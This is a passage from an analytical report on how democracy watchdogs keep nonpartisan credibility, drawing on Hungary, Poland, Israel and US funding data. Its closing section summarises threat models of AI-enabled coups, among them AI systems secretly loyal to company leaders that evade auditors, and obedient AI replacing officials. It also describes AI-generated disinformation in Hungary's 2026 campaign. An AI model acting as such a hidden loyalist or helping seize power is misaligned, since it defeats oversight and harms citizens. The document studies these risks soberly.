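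An investigation may also change who defends a watchdog. Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump’s NSPM-7* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups from different political camps jointly opposed the memorandum. A conservative group that joins such a statement gives Republicans a reason to read it. In September, two months before the midterms, Democrats on the Committee on House Administration published *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026), which accuses the administration of targeting nonprofits and weakening democracy. The accusations may be correct, but a party's report just before an election is likely to make the nonprofits look more partisan. The nonprofits did not choose the Democrats' support, but they can decide whether to appear at the Democrats' press conferences.

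### What the donors think

Many funders of this work doubt its effectiveness. Democracy Fund (2025), a foundation created by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, surveyed 151 foundations, donors, advisers and other funders of democracy work early in Trump's second term. Forty-four percent said that the past decade's efforts to improve the health of democracy had been largely unsuccessful, and 70 percent said that philanthropy lacked the strategies to improve American democracy significantly. The share who were optimistic about philanthropy's role fell from 64 percent in October 2024, just before the election, to 43 percent by February 2025.

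Part of that pessimism was probably a reaction to Trump's victory. If donors judged ten years of work by whether Trump lost, they were using a partisan measure of success. They may instead have been thinking about his attempt to overturn the 2020 election and his pardons for the people who attacked the Capitol, which would be reasonable nonpartisan grounds for disappointment. The published results do not show what respondents meant by "unsuccessful," or whether they blamed Republican distrust of the groups. The sample was small, and Democracy Fund warns that it shows only a general direction.

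Most foundations and pooled funds expected to give at least as much to democracy work in 2025 as in 2024. Twenty-six percent expected to give more, 42 percent expected to give the same, and 10 percent expected to give less. Individual donors seemed less steady. Among people who advise them or run donor networks, 36 percent expected giving to fall and 14 percent expected it to rise. The share of funders helping groups with legal threats rose from 30 percent in October to 47 percent in February. That money keeps watchdogs open but leaves less for their research and lawsuits.

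By November 2025, nearly a third of funders planned to revisit their long-term strategy within a year, and most expected to give at least as much in 2026. They planned to focus their election funding on grassroots organizing, civic engagement and voting rights. This work can all be legal and valuable, and the IRS explicitly allows nonpartisan voter drives. But when the money arrives mainly before elections and goes to places where most new voters will be Democrats, Republicans have a reason to see it as campaign money. Donors who want watchdogs to be seen as nonpartisan could also fund work between elections, including lawsuits against Democratic officials.

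## What comparisons across countries can show

Researchers have compared countries to learn which kinds of resistance to backsliding work. Most of this research measures protests, election results or defeated bills, not whether government supporters consider a watchdog group fair.

### Warnings from abroad

In *How to Flip the Script on the Authoritarian Playbook*, Milačić (2025) argues that people took warnings about their courts more seriously when they could see what had happened elsewhere. He interviewed about two dozen political and civil society figures in Hungary, Poland and Israel.

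Hungarians had no earlier example to learn from in 2010. Miklós Ligeti of Transparency International told Milačić that "we were surprised at every stage," and major antigovernment protests began only in 2014, over other issues. Poles had watched Hungary for five years when PiS took power, and Hungarians briefed them on what would come next. Organizers of the 2017 court protests repeated PiS leader Jarosław Kaczyński's promise, made four years before his party won, that "we will have Budapest in Warsaw." Jakub Kocjan of Akcja Demokracja called the comparison with Hungary "super important." In 2023, Israeli protest leaders spread short videos about Hungary and Poland and invited activists from both countries to advise them, and crowds chanted "this is not Poland" to Justice Minister Yariv Levin.

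Readers can check what Kaczyński said without having to trust the watchdog that quotes him. *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton 2022) found in American survey experiments that people saw the early steps that make a power grab possible as much less threatening than the power grab itself. Foreign examples may also help with this problem, because the history of a country that has been through both can show how one leads to the other.

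The timing weakens Milačić's argument about Israel. Eran Schwartz, who coordinated protests there, said that organizers looked closely at Hungary and Poland only "after a month or two." The protests had begun within days of Levin's announcement, so the foreign examples cannot explain how they started, but may have helped keep them going.

Poland and Hungary differed in how much power their governing parties had, as well as in what their citizens knew. Fidesz had a two-thirds majority and could rewrite the constitution, while PiS could not, so Polish protesters had a better chance of stopping some of the government's plans. Milačić acknowledges that other factors mattered, including statements by judges and prominent foreigners. He also argues that Hungary's civil society was about as capable as Poland's when backsliding began. That counters the explanation that Poland's civil society was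 stronger from the start, but it doesn't address the difference in majorities.

Milačić's interviewees took part in the events they described, so they can reliably report which slogans they used and who briefed them. But because they chose those slogans, they may overestimate how well the slogans worked. People who stayed home because the comparison with Hungary sounded exaggerated might have given a different account.

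Many PiS voters probably liked the idea of Budapest in Warsaw. Kaczyński had promised it, and had praised Viktor Orbán for showing "how we can win." Hungary was a warning only to people who already disliked what Orbán was doing. Quoting Kaczyński's promise may even have made civic groups such as Akcja Demokracja look more partisan, because Donald Tusk's Civic Platform, the main rival party, quoted it too.

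Milačić counts delays, splits in the ruling coalition and damage to the government's reputation as successes. These are sensible goals for a protest movement, but they don't include persuading opponents. In the Israeli panel survey described earlier, supporters of the judicial overhaul saw slightly less of a threat in May 2023 than in March, when organizers had probably begun using the foreign examples.

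### Testing a foreign warning

An American experiment comes closer to showing whether such warnings change minds. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024) recruited 32,059 participants for *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. One treatment, designed by Clayton and Michael Tomz, was a video of the violence and chaos that followed democratic collapse in Zimbabwe, Venezuela, Turkey and Russia. It ended with the question "Could it happen here?" and footage of the attack on the US Capitol. Participants then learned how they could defend democratic values.

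The video reduced partisan hostility and support for undemocratic candidates, according to Stanford University's summary. It also increased support for political violence. The researchers attributed the increase to Republican participants, many of whom saw the Capitol attack as a legitimate protest. In a follow-up with about half the participants, the treatments' effects on antidemocratic attitudes were less durable than their effects on partisan hostility.

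The video combined foreign and American footage, so it is unclear from the results which part caused which effect. A watchdog could reasonably leave out the Capitol, since the parties disagree about what happened there. Later tests with shorter videos had mixed results. Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Educating Citizens about Democratic Backsliding Increase Engagement with Democracy?* reports that explaining how backsliding unfolds generally made people more aware of threats, but that it was hard to hold people's attention with the videos on social media. Clayton added that researchers still need to learn how to turn awareness into action. The Israeli protesters' videos drew millions of views, but view counts do not show how many viewers changed their minds or watched to the end.

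Milačić also says that real examples work better than abstract messages. *Promoting democracy online*, an experiment with more than 40,000 people in 33 countries, suggests that general arguments can work too. Participants watched either an unrelated video or one about civic rights, the separation of powers, or democracy's economic and social results. The democracy videos increased support for democracy and willingness to defend it against hypothetical antidemocratic candidates. Researchers could test Milačić's claim directly by showing some people an argument with a foreign example and others the same argument without one.

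### Why some movements defeated governments

*Swimming against the populist tide* (Perevezentseva, 2025) compares movements against populist governments in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary between 2015 and 2025. The four countries share a communist past and similar political development, which should make it easier to identify what caused their different results. Perevezentseva used process tracing, following events in each country step by step to see whether the proposed cause led to the outcome. The evidence included news reports, published research and 31 interviews, all with people from Slovakia and Czechia.

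Perevezentseva counts a movement as successful if the populist incumbent lost a national parliamentary election, and she proposes three necessary conditions for success. The movement must stay publicly active for at least two consecutive years, it must appeal to shared values instead of partisan or group interests, and the opposition parties must coordinate before the election.

| | Poland | Czechia | Slovakia | Hungary |
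|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting movement | High | High | High | Low |
| Inclusive appeal | High | High | High | Low |
| Party coordination | High | High | Low | Low |
| Result | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |

Party coordination matches the result in every country, so it could explain all four results without the other two conditions. The ratings for lasting movements and inclusive appeals are identical, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Perevezentseva would need a country that had one without the other to do that.

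Some ratings are also debatable. Perevezentseva describes Poland's opposition in 2023 as a single coalition, but it ran three separate lists for the lower house. Hungary's opposition received a low rating even though six parties had backed a joint candidate for prime minister in 2022. The Hungarian parties did distrust each other and differ ideologically, as Perevezentseva points out. But parties can easily look more united if they won, so ideally someone who did not know the results would have rated them.

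Perevezentseva rates Slovakia as a failure, but it fits the definition of success better than that rating suggests. The movement For a Decent Slovakia formed after the journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée were murdered in 2018, and it helped force Prime Minister Robert Fico to resign. Fico's party then lost the 2020 election, although the opposition had not coordinated. Perevezentseva's rating rests on what followed: another populist party won, and Fico returned to power in 2023. That is a reasonable judgment about Slovak democracy, but it adds a requirement to the definition. If defeating the incumbent is enough, Slovakia shows that opposition parties can succeed without coordinating.

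A movement can also appeal broadly without being nonpartisan. Perevezentseva rates Poland's abortion-rights movement highly, and it drew women from different backgrounds and rural areas, but one of its best-known slogans was an obscenity aimed at PiS. The Czech movement Million Moments for Democracy banned partisanship at its protests against Prime Minister Andrej Babiš. It later endorsed both opposition coalitions in the 2021 parliamentary election and Petr Pavel, who beat Babiš, in the 2023 presidential election. The endorsements may have helped defeat Babiš, but they gave his voters good reason to think the movement had taken a side. His party won the next parliamentary election in October 2025, less than two months after the study appeared.

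### What Hungary's 2026 election changes

Since Orbán's defeat in April 2026, Hungary is no longer simply an example of failure. The winner, Tisza, was contesting its first parliamentary election (PISM, *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, 2026). Most opposition voters gathered behind this one new party, which did not build the kind of coalition that Perevezentseva had looked for.

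The three conditions might still hold if Tisza counts as the movement, because its leader, Péter Magyar, had been drawing large crowds since 2024. But Perevezentseva treated parties and movements separately, and combining them after the election would make the theory much harder to prove wrong. If Tisza counts only as a party, Hungary may show that a populist government can lose without the kind of lasting civic movement the study described.

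The earlier ratings covered the years through 2025, so the election does not make them wrong. Perevezentseva had written that Hungary was too authoritarian for the framework and that an opposition victory there was unlikely even under good conditions. Given that warning, the 2026 result does not refute the theory, but Hungary is also weak evidence for it. Perevezentseva also predicted that a Tisza government would probably resemble a younger version of Fidesz. It is too early to judge that prediction, although abolishing the Sovereignty Protection Office is evidence against it.

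### Lessons for American groups

*Defending Civic Space in the United States* (Brechenmacher 2024) draws on a wider range of countries to advise American groups on surviving government pressure. The article appeared six months before Donald Trump won a second term.

| Advice | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose restrictive bills early | Kenya, 2013 | More than 50 groups met regularly and found allies in parliament, which rejected the bill. |
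| Defend other groups | Uganda, 2017 | More than 17,000 people signed a petition to unfreeze ActionAid Uganda's bank accounts, and 300 packed a courtroom. |
| Find allies across political lines | Brazil, 2019 | A coalition of more than 200 groups helped defeat a plan to let the government supervise nongovernmental organizations. |
| Explain bills to legislators | Nigeria, since 2013 | Groups supplied legal analyses and debated a bill on national media, and several politicians dropped their support. |
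| Follow the law carefully | Hungary under Orbán | The government used tax audits against critics, and compliance did not always protect them. |

The Brazilian case is the most useful for understanding nonpartisan standing. Pacto pela Democracia coordinated the campaign, bringing together groups with different ideologies and pressing officials in Jair Bolsonaro's new government. Brechenmacher observes that stopping a restrictive law usually requires votes from the governing party. A group that needs those votes has a practical reason to speak respectfully to the party's supporters.

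Brechenmacher's advice to present a united front is riskier, because critics can then accuse separate groups of forming one camp, as they did in Hungary and Poland. She also recommends including business associations and religious groups that often agree with the government, which makes a coalition less open to that accusation.

She also suggests that groups talk about the practical good they do. Organizations in Kenya and Kyrgyzstan reminded legislators that their sector provides services and jobs. This approach suits charities that provide services, such as clinics, better than watchdog groups that take ministers to court.

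Brechenmacher cautions that local support does not always protect a group. It helped ActionAid Uganda, but Egypt's government crushed the Muslim Brotherhood after the 2013 coup partly because the group's enormous following made it a threat. She adds that American politicians may ignore public anger if it comes from the other party's voters.

Most of her cases ended well for the groups. To judge the advice, readers would also need to know how often similar coalitions failed. If 50 groups met regularly in another country and parliament passed the bill anyway, the meetings may not explain the outcome in Kenya.

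### Why the comparisons are difficult

With so few countries, several explanations can fit the same events. Milačić's later book, *Abandoning Democracy for the Nation* (2026), adds Serbia and Turkey and focuses on nationalism. Polish and Israeli opponents of the government used the national flag heavily, which could help explain their large crowds just as well as warnings from abroad do. The countries also influence one another. If Poles protested sooner because Hungarians had warned them, Poland is not a separate test of what makes people protest.

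Parties with similar support can win very different shares of seats under different electoral systems. In Hungary, Fidesz and its ally won 38.6 percent of the party-list vote in 2026 but 52 of 199 seats (26 percent), according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). In Poland, PiS won 35.4 percent of the vote in 2023 and 194 of 460 seats (42 percent). Poland elects its lower house by proportional representation, while Hungary fills more than half its seats in single-member constituencies. Tisza won 96 of those 106 constituencies, as D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026) reports. Comparing Fidesz and PiS by seats would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in their public support.

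The party system may also affect how voters respond to a watchdog. In 2023 a disillusioned Polish conservative could vote for the Third Way, a centrist alliance, without supporting Tusk's party. American Republicans usually have only the Democrats as a serious alternative, so they have more reason to reject a watchdog's criticism of Trump. Methods that won over moderate conservatives in Poland might therefore be less effective in the United States.

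Groups also change in response to attacks, which can make good practices look harmful. Suppose a government vilifies one watchdog and ignores another. The first publishes its accounts and hires conservatives to repair its reputation. A later survey finds that government supporters trust the first group less than the second. The attack caused both the distrust and the reforms, but a researcher who overlooks it may conclude that openness and conservative staff reduce trust.

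Finally, researchers tend to study organizations that are easy to find. Milačić interviewed prominent figures, and Perevezentseva asked academic contacts and earlier interviewees to suggest more people. Groups that closed, or that kept the government's supporters on their side by working quietly, are easy to miss. A fairer sample would start with a list made before the attacks, such as every organization that commented on court bills in a given year, and follow all of them, including any that later closed.

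### A better design

The best way to study nonpartisan credibility would be to survey the same people about specific organizations before and after a change of government. Interviewers would ask whether each organization would criticize the respondent's party and that party's main rival for the same conduct. They would also ask whether the respondent had heard of each organization, and include an invented name to identify people who were guessing.

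The survey would need comparison groups, because losing power changes what voters think of scrutiny in general, as Goldman and colleagues found among Republicans. Suppose the share of a defeated party's voters who consider a watchdog fair rises from 20 to 35 percent after it criticizes the new government. Over the same period, the share who consider a similar but silent watchdog fair rises from 20 to 30 percent. The change of power probably accounts for about 10 points of the first watchdog's gain, and its criticism for about 5. This assumes that the two watchdogs would have gained equally if both had stayed silent.

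Researchers could check the result with the experiment proposed earlier, which would show a random half of respondents the watchdog's criticism of the new government. Running the same survey in several countries would show whether the effect depends on the electoral system or on how long the old government attacked the watchdog.

The first survey has to be done before power changes hands. Researchers in Israel have only days to do it, because the Knesset is about to vote on Gadi Eisenkot's government, while American researchers have until the 2028 presidential election. It is too late in Hungary and Poland, unless an earlier survey included the right questions about named groups.

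The sample would also have to be large, because many people have never heard of individual watchdogs. If 30 percent of 1,000 respondents support the defeated party and a third of those have heard of a given watchdog, only about 100 people can give a useful answer. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 4,000 respondents in each country.

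## Lessons for groups that warn about AI and the entrenchment of incumbents

Some organizations now warn that an elected government could use artificial intelligence to make itself hard to remove. They have begun to face the same accusations as groups that monitor courts and elections, mainly that they are secretly partisan and serve their funders. Their warnings are also harder to believe than those of such monitors, because much of what they warn about has not happened.

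### What AI could do for an incumbent

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for AI far more capable than people, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. Most of the report concerns sudden seizures of power, some using autonomous weapons, but it also describes how AI could help an elected leader gradually remove checks on their power.

A leader who wants officials to do something unlawful needs their cooperation, and they can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If the leader replaced them with AI systems trained to obey, that check would disappear. Forethought is especially concerned about this happening in bodies that exist to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions.

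Cheap AI labor could also let a government use powers it now lacks the staff for. A tax office that can audit a few dozen organizations a year might instead examine every group that criticizes the president, and the police might monitor what thousands of opponents write. A leader with better AI than anyone else could tailor campaign messages to each group of voters and search the constitution for loopholes.

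Incumbents could entrench themselves without canceling an election. Qureshi introduces a podcast interview with Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who thinks elections, laws and strikes could continue to exist but lose most of their effect on the people in power.

AI might also help challengers. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, published by Stanford's law school, argues that a challenger with little money could compete with a well-funded incumbent by using AI to produce ads and talk to voters. George and Klaus (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, also describe opportunities for democracy alongside the threats. This argument is strongest for campaign tools that anyone can buy. It applies much less to the other two dangers, replacing officials and searching tax records, because only a government can do those things.

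Forethought wrote in an April 2025 report that its scenarios required AI far more capable than what existed then. AI systems have since become much better at carrying out long tasks on their own, which makes an automated government office easier to imagine, but the report's examples of leaders seizing power are still hypothetical.

*From Democracies to Autocracies (2026)* compared systems already in use across political regimes and found that the features that help authoritarian rule are not limited to one type of regime. These features include merged databases, weak oversight and too much reliance on automated decisions, and they do not depend on accurate or advanced AI. A watchdog can investigate a merged database today without settling any argument about future AI.

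### AI in Hungary's 2026 campaign

In December 2024, Fidesz politicians, pro-government media figures and influencers founded the National Resistance Movement. The company behind it started with only €7,500 in capital, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. Seven months later, the movement was the European Union's biggest buyer of political advertising on YouTube over a 30-day period, according to Telex's *Hungarian pro-government movement conducts Europe's most expensive political ad campaign on YouTube* (2025). The movement attacked "foreign-paid political adventurers" on its website but did not answer Telex's question about who was paying for its ads.

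The group spent more than €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube between mid-June and October 2025, according to the Daily Tribune (2025). Much of the money promoted AI-generated videos attacking Péter Magyar, most of them unlabeled. Judit Szakács, in the Reuters Institute's 2026 report on Hungarian media, cites an estimate that the platforms showed the videos 650 million times. That is about 68 showings per person in Hungary, although a showing does not mean anyone watched.

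Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU that autumn. Until then, actors aligned with Fidesz had accounted for 87 percent of political ad spending on the two platforms in Hungary. Some AI-generated videos still got past the platforms' filters as paid ads, and others spread without payment. Two Fidesz pages published a realistic video that showed a girl waiting for her father to return from war, then his capture and execution. It had about 1.5 million views across the two pages, according to Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*.

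Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Influence*, a study for Political Capital, that Fidesz and its allies used AI videos most, but that the opposition Democratic Coalition used them too. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sources, found anonymous TikTok accounts posting fabricated news reports about Magyar. TikTok confirmed that the accounts belonged to a covert influence operation, but this does not establish that Fidesz ran it.

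Researchers disagree about how many people the videos fooled. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes a telephone survey of 1,000 adults from late March 2026, in which 73 percent said they had seen manipulative AI content on social media. Of those, 52 percent had at some point been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 percent had believed a fake. But *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, judged that most of the AI content was easy to recognize and so had little power to deceive.

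Both findings can be true, because even if nine out of ten videos are obvious cartoons, the tenth can still fool a third of the people who see the campaign. The survey also relied on self-reports, so it missed anyone who believed a fake and never found out.

Fidesz lost despite the videos. Political Capital points to a credible challenger, the advertising ban, and advance warnings from journalists and from Magyar, who told voters which smears to expect. It also argues that propaganda could no longer override people's experience of public services and living costs. One election cannot show how much each of these mattered. Political Capital gives weight to the 90 percent of respondents who considered AI manipulation in politics unacceptable, but people can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it, so Fidesz might have lost by more without the videos.

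The prediction that AI would keep Orbán in power was wrong, but a group's record of who bought the ads, what they showed and whether they carried a label would have been accurate whoever won.

### Who issues the warnings and who pays for them

Few people specialize in this risk. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, counts a few dozen at a handful of organizations in *Extreme power concentration*. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million. Forethought's fundraising page on Manifund, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, reports that the group raised $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions. Longview and Coefficient Giving, which guide large donors, had recommended Forethought.

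Forethought also advises staff at leading AI companies, and its donation page includes praise from employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the page, Forethought's research was one of the main influences on how 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems. People who see the warning from both organizations may think each reached it independently, when 80,000 Hours relied heavily on Forethought.

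The wider field has political ties as well. For *AI and Democracy*, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 funders, researchers and advocates in 2025. They acknowledge that only a few were aligned with the Trump administration. They also disclose that the Packard Foundation commissioned the interviews and employs two of the authors, and that the third is on the board of TechTonic Justice, which one of the interviewees represents.

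AI companies and their owners now spend heavily on politics. By July 2026 Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, which Anthropic (2026) calls a nonpartisan organization that educates the public about AI. Anthropic gave the money on the condition that it not be used to influence a candidate's election. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* points out that educating the public can be hard to distinguish from influencing an election. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer," a Democrat, and asking voters to call him. The ad may count as education under tax law, but many viewers would take it as support for Gottheimer.

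Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. An opposing network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to replace state AI rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that favor AI safeguards or campaign against the industry spent $44.4 million of that, more than their opponents.

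Critics already connect this money to groups that present themselves as neutral. In September 2026, the Washington Examiner published Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026). Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts." The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, made a similar charge about money from the left in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*. Three weeks before the midterm elections, Axios ran Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). A reader who saw only that headline would have had little reason to distinguish a research group from a super PAC.

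Money from AI companies may be used to discredit groups that warn about AI, as foreign money was used against groups in Hungary and Israel. This is an inference, because the experiments on foreign funding did not test company funding. The accusation that a group serves its funder could be more damaging here, because an AI company can profit from rules that burden its rivals, while a European government gains little from a ruling on Hungarian judges. The company may also be one of the actors the group should be warning about.

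In Efrat and Yair's experiment, however, Israelis cared much less about who funded a group than about which political side it was on. American Republicans may likewise care less about Anthropic's money than about whether a group sounds like the Democrats. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an AI company as the donor.

The money can also come indirectly. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and related nonprofits could receive a large share. A group could then truthfully say it takes no money from AI companies while relying on donors whose wealth depends on one.

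### Practices and the evidence for them

The grades below rate the evidence that each practice protects a group's nonpartisan standing. "Moderate" means experiments support at least part of the practice, and "weak" means the evidence consists of reasoning, individual cases or indirect survey findings. No practice is graded "strong," because nobody has shown that any of them changed what an incumbent's supporters think of a watchdog.

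| Practice | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish standards before a case arises | Weak | The theory favors it, and an earlier bill strengthened the appeal against Berek, which still failed. |
| Apply them to every party and company | Moderate | Speakers who went against their own side changed some beliefs in experiments, but the experiments did not measure trust in the speaker. |
| Disclose funding | Moderate | American charity donors preferred transparent groups. Political opponents may not. |
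| Endorse no candidates | Moderate | *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden cost it trust among Trump supporters. |
| Set rules for staff who enter office or campaigns | Weak | The evidence comes from individual careers, mainly in Poland. |
| Work on concrete harms to ordinary people | Weak | Hungarians of both camps valued practical help, but Fidesz voters still disliked criticism of the government. |
| Prepare to scrutinize a friendlier government | Weak | Polish and Hungarian groups did so, but no poll shows how the losing side's voters responded. |

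A standard needs to be specific enough that people can tell when someone has broken it. Forethought recommends that government AI "should not serve partisan interests." Hardly anyone would oppose this, but two honest people could disagree about whether a particular program meets it. It also helps if parties accept the details before they know whom the rule will hurt, because they will then find it harder to call the rule partisan later. Krekó and colleagues report that political parties in Italy signed a code of conduct on the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in campaigns, which the fact-checking organization Facta had proposed.

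The standard should cover companies because they can also gain power through AI. Forethought warns that a company's leaders could build AI systems that secretly obey them, then sell those systems to the government. If a group's donors made their money at Anthropic, publicly criticizing Anthropic would be better evidence of its independence than criticizing OpenAI, because it could upset those donors.

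Besides its grants, a group could usefully disclose its donors' large holdings in AI companies, any free computing power it has received, and any advice its staff give to companies. It should publish this information before a journalist asks for it.

Rules for staff should cover jobs at AI companies as well as political posts. Because the field is so small, people move easily between funders, research groups and companies. One person who praises Forethought on its donation page now works at Anthropic and used to work for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which has recommended Forethought to donors. That career isn't improper, but outsiders may reasonably ask whether people in the field can check one another's work independently. A group could make researchers wait a year after leaving an AI company before they assess its products, and apply the same rule to people who come from a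 campaign.

When a group works on present harms, people can check its claims. Many of Shevin and colleagues' interviewees worried about automated welfare and policing decisions that people cannot appeal. If a computer wrongly stops a disabled man's benefits, he needs help whichever party runs the state, and his case file can prove the mistake. But a narrow focus can bring in people with different politics without persuading them about anything else, as the Israeli protests showed.

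A friendlier government will also build AI systems that its successors inherit. *AI Governance under Political Turnover (2026)* argues that fixed criteria, repeatable checks and other steps that make AI manageable in public offices can help later officials learn where the limits are and work around them. Before praising a program, a watchdog could ask whether it would be comfortable with the other party running that program.

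### A written test applied to two administrations

Suppose a watchdog in an American state publishes a test for government use of AI in elections. A Conservative government uses AI to flag 40,000 voter registrations for cancellation. Four years later, a Progressive government uses AI to send personalized reminders to 600,000 unregistered adults.

| Standard | Conservative registration check | Progressive reminders |
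|---|---|---|
| The government publishes the system's rules 90 days before using it | Pass | Pass |
| The system treats areas alike, within 5 percentage points, whichever party they favor | Pass: 51% of flags are in areas the governing party lost, which have 49% of voters | Fail: 70% of reminders go to areas the governing party won, which have 50% of unregistered adults |
| No more than 1% of a random sample contains errors | Fail: 120 of 1,000 flagged voters are eligible | Pass: 6 of 1,000 reminders contain a mistake |
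| An official spends at least five minutes on each decision that could take away a right | Fail: about 14 seconds each | Does not apply |
| The system does not promote or attack a party or candidate | Pass | Pass |

The sample's 12 percent error rate suggests that the Conservatives' system wrongly flagged about 4,800 of the 40,000 voters. With a sample of 1,000, the true number is probably between 4,000 and 5,600. The state can say that a person reviewed every case, but two officials did all the reviews in ten eight-hour days, which left them about 14 seconds per name. *From Democracies to Autocracies* calls such protections "symbolic safeguards."

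The Conservatives fail two standards and the Progressives one. The watchdog should publish that result without searching for a second fault in the reminders to make the totals equal. It should also explain that wrongly losing a registration is worse than missing a reminder, which the number of failures does not show.

A Conservative could fairly object that the test counts eligible voters whom the system flagged but not ineligible ones it missed. The group would do better to ask lawyers from both parties to comment on a draft before the first case, when it could still respond to this objection by adding a limit on missed cases. Adding the limit later would look like a concession to the Conservatives if they had already failed the test, or an attempt to make them fail if they had passed.

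The group can reduce bias by removing party names from the files before reviewers judge them. Reviewers will often guess the party anyway, because voter roll checks and registration drives have partisan associations in the United States. It would be better for a second team with different politics to score the same files, and for the group to publish any disagreement.

The numerical limits are judgment calls, and a government that knows a precise limit can game it, for example by aiming for 4.9 points when the limit is 5. The watchdog will also need data that officials may refuse to release. If they refuse, it should report that it could not check the system, using the same words for either party.

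### Where the comparison fails

Hungarian and Polish watchdogs could show people the text of a law or introduce them to a dismissed judge, and protesters in Poland could point to Hungary as a precedent. A group warning that a future president might replace civil servants with obedient AI can offer only an argument and a hypothetical scenario, because no country has yet had the kind of AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes.

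Some of the warnings are also very hard to disprove. Forethought expects that outside auditors might fail to detect a secretly loyal AI system, especially if the company that built it had better technology than they did. A clean audit would not reassure people who already believed the warning. Auditors also need access to the company's models and training data, so a group that wants to check the claim may have to depend on that company's cooperation.

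If safeguards work, the public cannot tell an averted disaster from a false alarm. Fidesz's experience shows how warnings can lose their effect. The party spent the campaign telling Hungarians that war was close, but the share who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, according to a survey cited by Political Capital. People may have had other reasons to worry less, and Fidesz was exaggerating, but a group with an honest warning could still lose its audience in the same way if it repeated the warning every month without new evidence.

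It would help a group to label each statement as an observed use, a test result or a forecast, and to write down what evidence would make it less worried. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) is a useful model because it reports improvement as well as decline. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* presents an early index of how vulnerable countries are to backsliding with the help of AI, which it calls a pilot, and invites criticism. Even a finished index would measure conditions that its designers expect to matter, since there are too few cases to check whether those conditions do matter.

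The groups also disagree about whom to fear. *New 80k problem profile*, a post by the person who wrote 80,000 Hours' page, reports that some specialists worry mainly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. Measures against one can strengthen the other. For example, closer government oversight would make it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so. Court watchdogs rarely face this trade-off when they try to limit a government's control of judges.

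Warnings about AI can give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to grab power before a rival does. 80,000 Hours recommends less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs," and more work on safeguards than on detailed descriptions of how a takeover might succeed. The less hostile language may also make it easier for a governing party's supporters to listen, although nobody appears to have tested it on them.

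AI groups have one advantage, which is that American disputes over AI still divide each party internally, whereas disputes over courts in Hungary, Poland and Israel had become contests between the government and the opposition. Gage describes six factions, including populists on the Trump-supporting right separate from the pro-industry "Tech Right," and Leading the Future has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Forethought adds that even powerful leaders have reason to want limits, because they cannot be sure who will control the technology next. A Republican who distrusts Democrats with AI and a Democrat who distrusts Trump with it could both support the same written test, if they see it before its first result.
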